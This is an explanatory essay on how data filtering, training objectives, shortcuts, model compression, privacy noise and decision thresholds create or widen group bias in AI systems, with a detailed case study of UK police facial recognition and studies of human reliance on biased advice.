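An uneven filter matters for decisions only if it changes how the finished model behaves. Dodge and colleagues found that a model pretrained on C4 tended to link Arabs with negative descriptions and Jews with positive ones, and that C4 used positive words more often near "Jewish" than near "Arab". This match is only a correlation. To test whether filtering affects a model's behavior, researchers have to train similar models on differently filtered data and compare them.

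OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* compares two image generators trained with the same settings, one on the full dataset and the other on data without the pictures that OpenAI's filters had classed as violent or sexual. The model trained on filtered data generally produced less explicit content. But when asked for "a ceo", it produced almost exclusively men, whereas the model trained on the full dataset showed a weaker bias towards men. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%, perhaps because more of the pictures of women were sexualised, or because the filters made more mistakes on them. OpenAI does not give the number of men and women in the generated pictures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

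Reweighting the training pictures reversed much of the bias that filtering had introduced. OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a picture came from the unfiltered rather than the filtered dataset. A picture with a probability of 0.8 got a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1% of their original values, and the model generated pictures more like those of a model trained on unfiltered data.

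For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones for the worst content. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this reduced the bias against generating women. But the model's pictures were still unrepresentative, because by default the people in them tended to be white, young and female.

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the common practice of keeping only images with English captions. They trained image-recognition models, each on 10 billion image-text pairs, and compared their accuracy on three sets of images.

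| Captions in the training data | Household objects worldwide | Landmarks worldwide | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 48.5% | 43.8% | 70.4% |
| All languages | 48.8% | 46.2% | 66.8% |
| All languages, translated into English | 50.0% | 49.5% | 68.2% |

The English-only model was 32.5 percentage points less accurate on objects from the poorest households than on those from the richest. With translated captions from all languages, the gap was 27.4 points. Dropping the language filter without translating the captions barely changed overall accuracy on household objects, so the filter was only part of the problem. The English-only model scores higher on ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from Western countries, so a developer who tests only on ImageNet would keep the filter. Pretraining on data from all languages, then training briefly on English captions, largely avoided the trade-off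 between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on household objects.

For language models, the main argument for toxicity filters is that they make toxic output less likely. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models on different selections of data. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text. But the same tool, Perspective API, both filtered the data and scored the output. If it rates harmless dialect as toxic, a model that merely uses less of that dialect will score as less toxic.

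The same filtering made the models worse at recognising toxicity, even after further training on that task. The models that recognised it best were trained on data from which the *least* toxic pages had been removed. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants a model to moderate posts. The filtering also made the models worse at answering general questions, by 2.7% on average with the strictest threshold, though the loss of 39% of the data may explain this.

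Quality filtering improved most abilities, including recognising toxicity, but increased toxic output. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that such filters keep many toxic pages, which may explain some of the increase but not all of it, because removing the highest-quality pages also increased toxic output.

Removing toxic text can also weaken a model's stereotypes. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained small language models on a dataset in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. They measured how often each model preferred a stereotyped sentence to one that contradicted the stereotype. Removing the toxic sentences significantly reduced this preference and slightly harmed the models' language ability. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed language ability as much without reducing the preference as much, so the smaller dataset does not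 explain the improvement. However, results on such stereotype tests correlate only weakly with bias in practical tasks.

After pretraining, chatbots go through further training, called post-training, which may weaken a filter's effects. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares models trained with and without a filter on text about AI, both of which also learned from added examples of well-behaved AI. The difference in undesirable behaviour largely disappeared after post-training. This may not hold for filters on text about demographic groups. In the experiments by Longpre's and Pouget's teams, some effects of filtering persisted after further training. None of these experiments tested decisions about individual people, so they do not show how much filtering contributes to bias when, for example, an employer uses a language model to screen job applicants.

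## Training: how the learning method adds to or creates a difference

After preparing the training data, developers choose what to train the model to optimize, whether to use one model for everyone, and whether to shrink the model before release. Because of these choices, two teams with identical data can produce models that treat the same group quite differently.

### The lowest average error

Training usually adjusts a model until its average error on the training data is as low as possible. If groups A and B make up shares *p*A and *p*B of the data, and the model errs on shares *e*A and *e*B of their members, then

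average error = *p*A × *e*A + *p*B × *e*B

Suppose A is 90% of the data and the developer can choose between two rules.

| | Errors in A | Errors in B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 5% | 40% | 8.5% |
| Rule 2 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Training for the lowest average error picks rule 1. Training for the worst-off group, which minimises the larger of *e*A and *e*B, picks rule 2. Among 1,000 people, rule 1 makes 45 mistakes in A and 40 in B, while rule 2 makes 90 in A and 10 in B. Switching to rule 2 therefore prevents 30 mistakes in B but adds 45 in A. Statistics can't determine whether that is a good exchange, and a developer who keeps the usual objective of lowest average error decides in A's favour, perhaps without noticing.

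The result also depends on the relative sizes of the groups. If B made up more than one seventh of the data, rule 2 would have the lower average error too. Giving each member of B more than one and a half times the weight of everyone else would have the same effect.

A and B conflict here only because the same rule applies to both. Using rule 1 for A and rule 2 for B would lower the average error to 5.5%. A flexible model may learn this combination without help if its inputs reveal who belongs to B, but only with enough examples from B.

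### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Training usually minimizes average error, so it does not distinguish between a sign of disease in a medical image and a sign of where the image was taken if both lower that error.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. The researchers trained neural networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then tested them on images of new patients from those two systems and on the Indiana images.

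The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
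| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test images and 0.815 in Indiana. But it scored only 0.733 and 0.805 when tested on each of its own hospitals alone, so it was no worse at reading Indiana's X-rays than its own. The combined result was higher because a model can raise its score on that test by telling the hospitals apart. Ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861. The models trained on one hospital did lose accuracy at the other. Their smaller drops in Indiana were not statistically significant, but only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

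Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal marker that technicians place in the corner of an image differs in style between hospitals, but most other parts of the image were also enough to identify its source.

To test whether the models used this, Zech and colleagues drew new training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on data from the two hospitals and 0.732 on data from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, which made the hospital a strong predictor of the label, the AUC rose to 0.899 on data from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 on data from Indiana.

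In the original data, the odds of pneumonia were about 43 times as high at Mount Sinai as at NIH, partly because Mount Sinai's pneumonia labels included cases a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. A model that uses the hospital as a cue could give an NIH patient a far lower pneumonia score than a Mount Sinai patient with identical lungs.

Other shortcuts work at every hospital but fail the patients who most need a diagnosis. X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the tube that doctors inserted to treat it. Zech and colleagues point out that a model that relies on the tube may do well on any hospital's archive but miss collapsed lungs in emergency patients who haven't been treated yet.

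Recent models still perform differently at new hospitals. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH images and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. One network's average AUC fell from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford on the findings those two datasets shared, and rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi on the findings shared there. Its thresholds transferred much less well. At the threshold chosen on NIH data, it detected 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs at NIH but only about one of Stanford's 121. Shortcuts may not fully explain these differences, because the labels were also produced differently. Software extracted NIH's labels from written reports, while panels of radiologists agreed on the others.

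Hospitals often rely on heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, to expose this kind of problem. In the same study, for at most 57.5% of findings, the hottest point lay inside the area that radiologists had outlined, compared with 88.8% when radiologists marked a point themselves. Once the model's own confidence was taken into account, checking whether the heatmap focused on the chest gave almost no further help in identifying wrong predictions.

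### Age and sex as shortcuts

A patient's age or sex can also serve as a shortcut. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites the same team's earlier finding that classifiers for Alzheimer's disease used signs of sex and race that people could not see in brain scans.

A demographic shortcut is hard to tell from real biology. If removing all information about age from a model's internal representation of an eye makes the model worse at detecting glaucoma, the model may have been treating older-looking eyes as diseased, or ageing and glaucoma may change the eye in similar ways. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, separates these explanations by pairing each diseased patient with a healthy one of similar age and, where there are enough patients, the same sex. Age and sex then no longer predict the diagnosis, so if they were only a shortcut, removing them should not make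 detection worse.

Sharma tested six models on eye photographs and chest X-rays. Removing information about age and sex reduced accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and task, by up to 0.09 in AUC. After matching for age and sex, no loss exceeded 0.005, the smallest effect the test could reliably detect. This suggests that the models used age and sex as shortcuts, although the dataset with the largest losses had only 79 matched pairs.

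In that dataset, the healthy people were younger than the patients. Training one model further on it left the AUC unchanged but made the glaucoma score follow age nearly twice as closely in healthy eyes. Healthy older people would then be more likely to get a false alarm, and a developer who checked only the AUC would miss the problem.

### Looking for shortcuts before training

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built a tool called G-AUDIT to find possible shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported the published study in July. An earlier version of the paper, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues' *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), explains the method. For each attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of the picture, the tool estimates two things:

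- Utility: how strongly the attribute goes with the label.
- Detectability: how well software can recover the attribute from the image, text or table itself.

An attribute is likely to become a shortcut only if it correlates with the label and the model can detect it in the input. If a hospital treats sicker patients but nothing in its images identifies the hospital, an image model can't use the hospital as a shortcut.

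Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to 25,331 pictures of skin lesions labelled malignant or benign. A picture's year, height and width ranked highest, with utilities of about 0.05 and detectabilities near 0.87. Age had a utility of 0.035 but a detectability of only 0.112, and skin colour had a utility of zero. Height and width probably indicate which camera or clinic a picture came from, and traces of them remained even after the researchers resized every picture to the same size. In experiments with an artificial cue of similar utility, the AUC fell by about 0.2 in the worst case.

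The result for skin colour shows only that skin colour did not predict malignancy in this dataset. A model could still work less well on dark skin, because the dataset could hold too few pictures of it. The tool also cannot test an attribute that nobody recorded. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a model that had learned to associate doctors' pen marks on the skin with cancer, and produced 40% more false positives when such marks were present. If the dataset has no column for pen marks, someone has to think of adding one before the tool can test their effect.

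### One model or several

Using a single model for everyone can also cause what Suresh and Guttag call aggregation bias, which arises when the same input means different things in different groups. One of their examples is HbA1c, a blood measurement that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. Its levels differ in complex ways between ethnic groups and between men and women, so a single model may not work well for any group, even if all groups are equally represented in the training data.

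Suppose a blood marker indicates illness above 50 in group A and above 40 in group B. A single cutoff of 50 misses everyone in B with a reading between 40 and 50, while a cutoff of 40 wrongly flags everyone in A in that range. If A is much larger, a cutoff at or near 50 will usually give the lowest average error.

Separate models avoid this conflict, but each has less data to learn from, which may be why they did not help in the clinical risk study described earlier. As a compromise, developers can share some parts of a model between groups and fit other parts separately.

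The pneumonia experiment compares hospitals rather than demographic groups. At NIH, the pooled model had an AUC of 0.733, compared with 0.750 for NIH's own model. At Mount Sinai, the pooled model had an AUC of 0.805, compared with 0.802 for Mount Sinai's own model. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so pooling had little effect at either hospital. It may have helped in Indiana, where the pooled model scored highest.

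### Making a model smaller

Large models are expensive to run, so developers often compress them. Pruning removes some of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or whole layers of them. Quantization stores the weights less precisely. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Developers usually check that overall accuracy has barely changed, but accuracy for one group can still have changed more.

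In an early experiment, reported in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training set and blond women 14%. Removing 95% of the weights reduced accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%, while the false positive rate rose by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for women. The researchers took this as evidence that compression amplifies bias, but the evidence is less clear when these relative increases are applied to the original rates.

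| | Men, full model | Men, pruned | Women, full model | Women, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.9% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| False negative rate | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |

In percentage points, false negatives rose more for women, and the gaps between men and women narrowed slightly on both measures. Pruning spread the new errors unevenly, but whether it increased the bias depends on how one measures it. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) later reported that developers could remove up to 90% of a network's weights without adding bias if they pruned it in a particular way and trained it further.

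Two studies from September 2026 tested speech recognition with versions of OpenAI's Whisper model. Both measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) connected Whisper to a language model and removed layers from the part that processes sound. After each cut, they retrained the connection on the same speech data.

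| Layers removed (of 32) | All speakers | Asian speakers | Black speakers | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 13.7% | 27.2% | 13.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 13.1% | 28.1% | 15.0 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 37.6% | 26.5% | 51.0% | 24.5 | 1.9 |

Removing two layers slightly improved the system overall but made it slightly worse for Black speakers, the only group whose error rate rose significantly. A developer who looked only at the average would have released it. The change is under one percentage point, and the researchers trained each version only once, so some of it may come from chance in training. Removing eight layers nearly doubled the gap in percentage points between Asian and Black speakers, but it also nearly doubled both groups' error rates, so the ratio hardly changed. Gaps between accents in a second set of recordings did not clearly widen.

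Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) provide the stronger evidence in *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*. They removed half the weights of a large Whisper model without retraining it. The word error rate rose by 7.89 percentage points for Black speakers and 0.43 for Asian speakers, which more than doubled the gap between the two groups. If each error takes five seconds to correct, the difference in correction time grew from 30 to 64 seconds per minute of speech. Differences in background noise did not explain the gap.

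The other forms of compression had mixed effects. Distillation narrowed the gaps in 21 of 27 comparisons. Under one form of quantization, the smallest Whisper model got stuck repeating itself, or produced far too much text, in 6.33% of recordings by Yoruba speakers, up from 1.23%. The largest model showed no significant increase in such errors for any African accent.

Results for chatbots and other language models are just as varied. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that stronger quantization consistently reduced the share of unbiased answers in one test. In another, which measured how unequally a model gave positive outcomes to different groups, a LLaMA model's score fell from 6.1 to 0.4 with one method and rose to 13.8 with another, even though the second method stored the weights more precisely. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric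 Harms of LLM Compression*, tested 11 methods on three language models and found that the overall score can stay stable while biases change in opposite directions. For instance, a model may become more likely to stereotype old people and less likely to stereotype women, and the two changes may cancel out in the average. No rule reliably predicts which group compression will harm, so developers need to test the compressed model.

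### Adding noise to protect privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a trained model would be almost equally likely to turn out the same way whether or not any one person's record was in the data. It makes it harder to extract someone's medical history from the model, for example. A common way to achieve it changes each step of training:

1. For each record, calculate the adjustment to the model that would reduce the error on that record.
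2. Shrink any adjustment that exceeds a fixed limit.
3. Add up the adjustments, add random noise to the total, and change the model accordingly.

Limiting each record's pull and then adding random noise can both work against a small group. In a batch of 90 records from group A and 10 from group B, the two groups might pull one of the model's weights in opposite directions. If the model already fits A fairly well but fits B badly, each A record might pull with a strength of 1 and each B record with a strength of 12. Without privacy protection, B's total pull of 120 outweighs A's 90, and the model improves for B. If each record's pull is limited to 1, B's total falls to 10 and the model moves in A's favour instead. Random noise with a typical size of 10 would then be as large as B's total pull but only a ninth of A's.

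This conflict is hard to avoid entirely, because a method that hides the influence of any one record also limits what a model can learn from a few records. The harm shrinks as the group grows or if the developer accepts weaker privacy. It is also much smaller when B's pattern is similar to A's, because B then benefits from A's examples.

### Models that are equally accurate but treat people differently

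Rule 1 in the earlier example makes 85 mistakes per 1,000 people, 45 in A and 40 in B. Another rule might also make 85, with 75 in A and 10 in B. Training for the lowest average error gives no reason to prefer either rule, but members of B are four times as likely to suffer a mistake under rule 1 as under the other.

Equally accurate models can also make different decisions about the same person. Two models that each make 85 mistakes in yes-or-no decisions may be wrong about the same 85 people, or about two entirely separate groups of 85. In the second case, their decisions differ for 170 people, whose results depend on which model the developer happened to keep.

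Such alternatives arise easily because training usually starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order. In their hair-colour experiment, Hooker and colleagues trained 30 full networks and 30 with 30% of the weights removed. The two sets averaged 94.73% and 94.75% accuracy, yet their most common answers differed for 555 images. Accuracy on those images was only about 50%, so many were probably close calls that chance could decide. This hardly matters for hair colour, but in lending it would mean that an applicant was refused only because of which version of the model the lender used.

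The choice among these models therefore affects how people are treated, even if the developer just keeps the first one that is accurate enough. Developers can train several models and, among those with similar accuracy, pick the one with the smallest gap between groups. They should then check that gap on new data. If a test set has 100 members of B and the true error rate is 10%, the measured rate will typically be off by about three percentage points, so much of the apparent advantage of the best of 50 models may be due to luck.

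### Is bias a data problem?

Some researchers attribute bias mainly to data. Drenkow and colleagues, for instance, call the bias of medical models "inherently tied to the data". The argument for this view is that most training methods include no instruction to treat groups differently, and many use no group labels, so any difference must come from patterns in the records. The opposing argument is that the choice of method must matter too, because different methods can produce different gaps between groups from the same records.

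Good experiments support both the view that bias comes from the training data and the view that it comes from the learning method. Zech and colleagues kept the type of network the same and changed only how pneumonia cases were distributed between hospitals. When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the difference between internal and external results almost disappeared. Ginjala and colleagues left the training data unchanged and pruned a finished model. Far more of the new errors affected Black speakers than Asian speakers.

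The two rules at the start of this section show why both can be right. When group B makes up 10% of the data and training minimizes average error, the gap between the groups is 35 percentage points. Either raising B's share to 20% or keeping the same data and training for the worst-off group makes rule 2 the better choice and removes the gap. Since either change removes the whole gap, it can't be meaningfully split into a percentage caused by the data and a percentage caused by the algorithm.

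The experiments show that the learning method, and not only the data, contributes to bias. They suggest that large gaps often begin in the data and that the method then widens or narrows them. The error rate for Black speakers was already twice that for Asian speakers before Kolluri and colleagues removed any layers. Changing the method also can't repair a bad label, such as medical costs used in place of illness, because training measures errors against that label.

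Anyone who compresses one of OpenAI's Whisper models can widen the gap between speakers without seeing the recordings used to train it, so the data alone is not to blame. According to Ginjala and colleagues, users download one large Whisper model more than four million times a month, and others have published many compressed versions.

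## From scores to decisions, and from decisions to new data

Most of the models described so far produce a score, and whoever uses the model has to choose the threshold for acting on that score. Applying the same threshold to everyone still produces different error rates for two groups whenever their scores are spread differently, even if every score is correct.

### One threshold, unequal errors

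Suppose an office screens 1,000 benefit applications from each of two groups, and its scores are calibrated within both. This means that in each group, 10% of the applications scored 0.1 contain a mistake, as do 40% of those scored 0.4 and 70% of those scored 0.7.

| Score | A: applications | A: with a mistake | B: applications | B: with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 700 | 70 | 400 | 40 |
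| 0.4 | 200 | 80 | 300 | 120 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 70 | 300 | 210 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the office investigates 100 applications from A and 300 from B, and finds mistakes in 70% of them in both groups. But it wrongly investigates 30 of the 780 faultless applications in A (3.8%) and 90 of the 630 in B (14.3%), because more of B's applications have high scores and some of those are faultless. The office also misses 68% of the mistakes in A and 43% of those in B.

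Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises the false positive rates to 19.2% and 42.9%. The gap between them grows from 10 percentage points to 24, while their ratio falls from 3.7 to 2.2, so whether the lower threshold is "more biased" depends on whether one reports the gap or the ratio. Separate thresholds for A and B could equalise one kind of error, but would mean treating applicants with the same score differently.

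In face recognition, the same score may mean different things for different groups. Suppose the police search a database for people who are not in it, so every match is wrong. The best match has a similarity score that averages 0.65 in group A and 0.70 in group B, with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 0.05 in each.

| Threshold | False positives in A | False positives in B | Ratio |
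|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7 |
| 0.80 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 17 |
| 0.85 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 43 |

Raising the threshold protects both groups and narrows the gap between them in percentage points, but it worsens the ratio. This also happened in a test of the system British police use.

### The Police National Database

UK police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, for instance from a shop's camera, with about 19 million custody photographs. They do this about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software, made by Cognitec, returns a list of similar faces. A trained operator examines the list, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms.

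The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the software that the government commissioned. The testers photographed 401 volunteers, most of them from agencies for actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 images. The volunteer was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent from it in 3,914. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for an absent person that return someone else. The false match rate, by contrast, is a share of pairs of photos.

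| Threshold | True matches found, all groups | False positives: white | False positives: Asian | False positives: Black | False positives: Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

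The Black rate is about four times the white rate at 0.70, ten times at 0.75 and well over a hundred times at 0.80. The last ratio is very uncertain because the white rate of 0.04% has an equally large standard error and may come from a single false match, but the gap itself is not in doubt. Black men had a rate of 0.4% at 0.80, so an average for all Black people greatly understates the rate for Black women.

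If the suspect is in the database in 300 of 1,000 searches, and the software finds 99% of those suspects, investigators get 297 correct leads. With a false positive rate of 9.9%, the other 700 searches add about 69 wrong leads, so nearly one lead in five points to the wrong person. With a rate of 0.04%, about one lead in a thousand does.

The test does not show why the rates differ. The database held about 30,000 pictures for each sex in each of the three ethnic groups, so the differences do not come from some groups having more pictures to be confused with. The National Physical Laboratory did not examine the training data, so its results do not show that the data caused the bias. Cognitec says that newer versions are much less biased. Biometric Update reported that the police were using version 5.5 when the current one was 5.9.

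A threshold of 0.90 eliminated false positives in the test, but the share of true matches the software found then differed by group: 98% for Asian subjects, 91% for white subjects and 87% for Black subjects. A missed match does little harm to the person in the picture, who may even benefit from it, but it harms the investigation and the victim.

False positives harm people whose custody photographs are in the database, since they may become suspects. Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person searched for, so who is harmed also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated this effect at a threshold of 0.70. If all six combinations of sex and ethnicity were searched for equally often, Black women would be 37% of the top wrong candidates. If searches followed the pattern of arrests, Black women would be 9%, though they make up only about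 1% of the arrests used in the calculation. White men make up 69% of the arrests and would be 29% of the wrong candidates.

#### The threshold that the police raised and lowered again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, describes what followed, based on police documents. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. According to one document, "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

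At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have left about 10,500 more searches without a possible match. These figures do not show how many of the lost matches were correct. On the volunteers' photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduces the share of true matches found by only seven percentage points. The case for the reversal therefore depends on which of two explanations is right: either most of the lost leads were wrong, or pictures from real crimes score far lower than the clear, well-posed pictures in the test, and the forces lost many real suspects.

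The council and the Home Office refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold was in use. But the Home Office says that "at the operational setting used by police" the software returned the true match in over 99% of the test searches. In the laboratory's table, thresholds of 0.85 and 0.90 returned it less often than that, which suggests a setting of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Jones (2026) explains that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches.

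The Home Office published the test in December 2025. It said that the bias occurred "in a limited set of circumstances" and that the human checks had always been in place. It also said that it had bought a new algorithm, that the police had reissued their guidance, and that it had asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this "disappointing". APCC (2025), which represents elected police and crime commissioners, said that the police had deployed the system without adequate safeguards, though it knew of no individual case of harm.

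The police documents likewise recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025. But the number of people questioned after a wrong match is unknown, so this is weak evidence that the checks worked.

#### What the inspectors found

In November 2026, the police inspectorate HMICFRS reported on retrospective facial recognition (RFR), the search of existing pictures. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some acted on possible matches without making enough further enquiries, which led to inappropriate action in a small number of cases. Users also uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors confirmed that the algorithm was still more likely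 to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

These findings undercut the Home Office's main defence, which depended on officers treating every match as a lead to be checked. The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, which leaves the people in them exposed to false matches.

CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face-comparison software, reports that the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. It adds that the police did not always record their use of the system. If the 74% and the earlier 56% measure the same thing, the police have not gone back to the stricter threshold.

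#### The replacement

The new algorithm comes from the French company Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), every true match scored at least 3,981 on Idemia's scale and every false match at most 3,051, so any threshold between those scores gave perfect results for every group. At a much looser threshold, the false positive rate was 5% of searches overall, with 3.5% for white, 6.3% for Asian and 6.6% for Black subjects. These differences were not statistically significant and are far smaller than Cognitec's.

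The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) goes further and calls the new algorithm "without bias". The test supports this only for a range of thresholds, on good photographs and with a database about a hundredth the size of the real one. A larger database makes each search more likely to find a close lookalike, and a blurred picture lowers the score of a true match, so the gap between 3,051 and 3,981 may disappear in practice. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test does promise to monitor fairness in use and adjust the settings if needed.

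The police had been due to start using the new algorithm in 2026, but in November 2026 the Home Office said that forces could roll it out "from next year", and announced plans for a law and a watchdog. Forces may still press for a lower threshold again if the fair one gives them too few leads, an objection also raised at the time of the reversal.

"No significant difference" can also mean that a test was too small to find one. For the Cognitec software at 0.85, the laboratory judged the differences in false positives too small to assess as significant, although the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women. The *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reports no significant differences at the two stricter of its three thresholds, which is weaker evidence against small gaps than against large ones.

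### Do people correct the system or follow it?

Human review can remove bias only if the reviewers recognise the system's mistakes, and recognising an unfamiliar face is hard. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave people lists of similar faces that software had picked from a passport database. The participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better, so training can help, though daily practice alone evidently didn't.

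The software's decision also influences the person who checks it. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, asked volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Telling them that a computer or another person had declared a match, or a non-match, shifted their ratings by a full step on the scale. This changed how much similarity the volunteers required before calling two faces the same, but not how well they could tell faces apart.

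*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how biased advice affects hiring choices. In the experiment, 528 people chose between job candidates with the help of a simulated AI system. The candidates' CVs were comparable in quality and signalled race through names and memberships. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, people chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the system's advice favoured one race, they chose that race's candidates up to 90% of the time. Participants who first took a test of unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit a stereotype, a modest gain compared with the effect of the advice.

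Such experiments probably overstate how easily an experienced recruiter would follow a system's advice. The participants had little information beyond the CVs and nothing to lose from a bad hire. Because the candidates were equal, they also had no good reason to reject the advice. Still, recruiters often face near-equal candidates, and that is when they are most tempted to let the system decide.

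Evidence from the child-welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, points the other way. An algorithm there scores calls that report possible neglect or abuse, and workers decide which to investigate. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the rate of investigation. The workers' actual decisions reduced it to 9%. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) had already found that workers in such an office were less likely to follow a score when a technical fault had made it wrong.

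These workers had heard the caller's account and could look up facts that the score did not reflect, whereas an operator who compares two photographs has only the photographs. But extra information is not enough by itself, since the doctors who used the health-care cost algorithm knew their patients and still corrected little of its bias. It may also matter whether people know what the score leaves out. Many of these doctors may not have known that the algorithm predicted cost rather than illness.

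Biased advice can continue to affect people's decisions after they stop using the system that gave it. In *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had people classify images for an invented medical diagnosis with help from a system that made one systematic error. People who had used the system kept making the same error when they no longer had its help. If an institution later uses such judgements as labels, the next model will learn the error from humans.

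Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran a whole cycle of this kind in *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements*. People judged whether sets of faces looked more happy or more sad, and called about 53% of the sets sad when the correct share was 50%. A model trained on their answers called about 65% sad. New participants called about 50% sad at first, and about 56% when they could see the model's answers. The model had amplified a small human bias and passed it to people who did not have it before.

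### How patrols and records reinforce each other

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, and the police patrol there. The police record the crimes they find on patrol, and the software uses those records in its next forecast.

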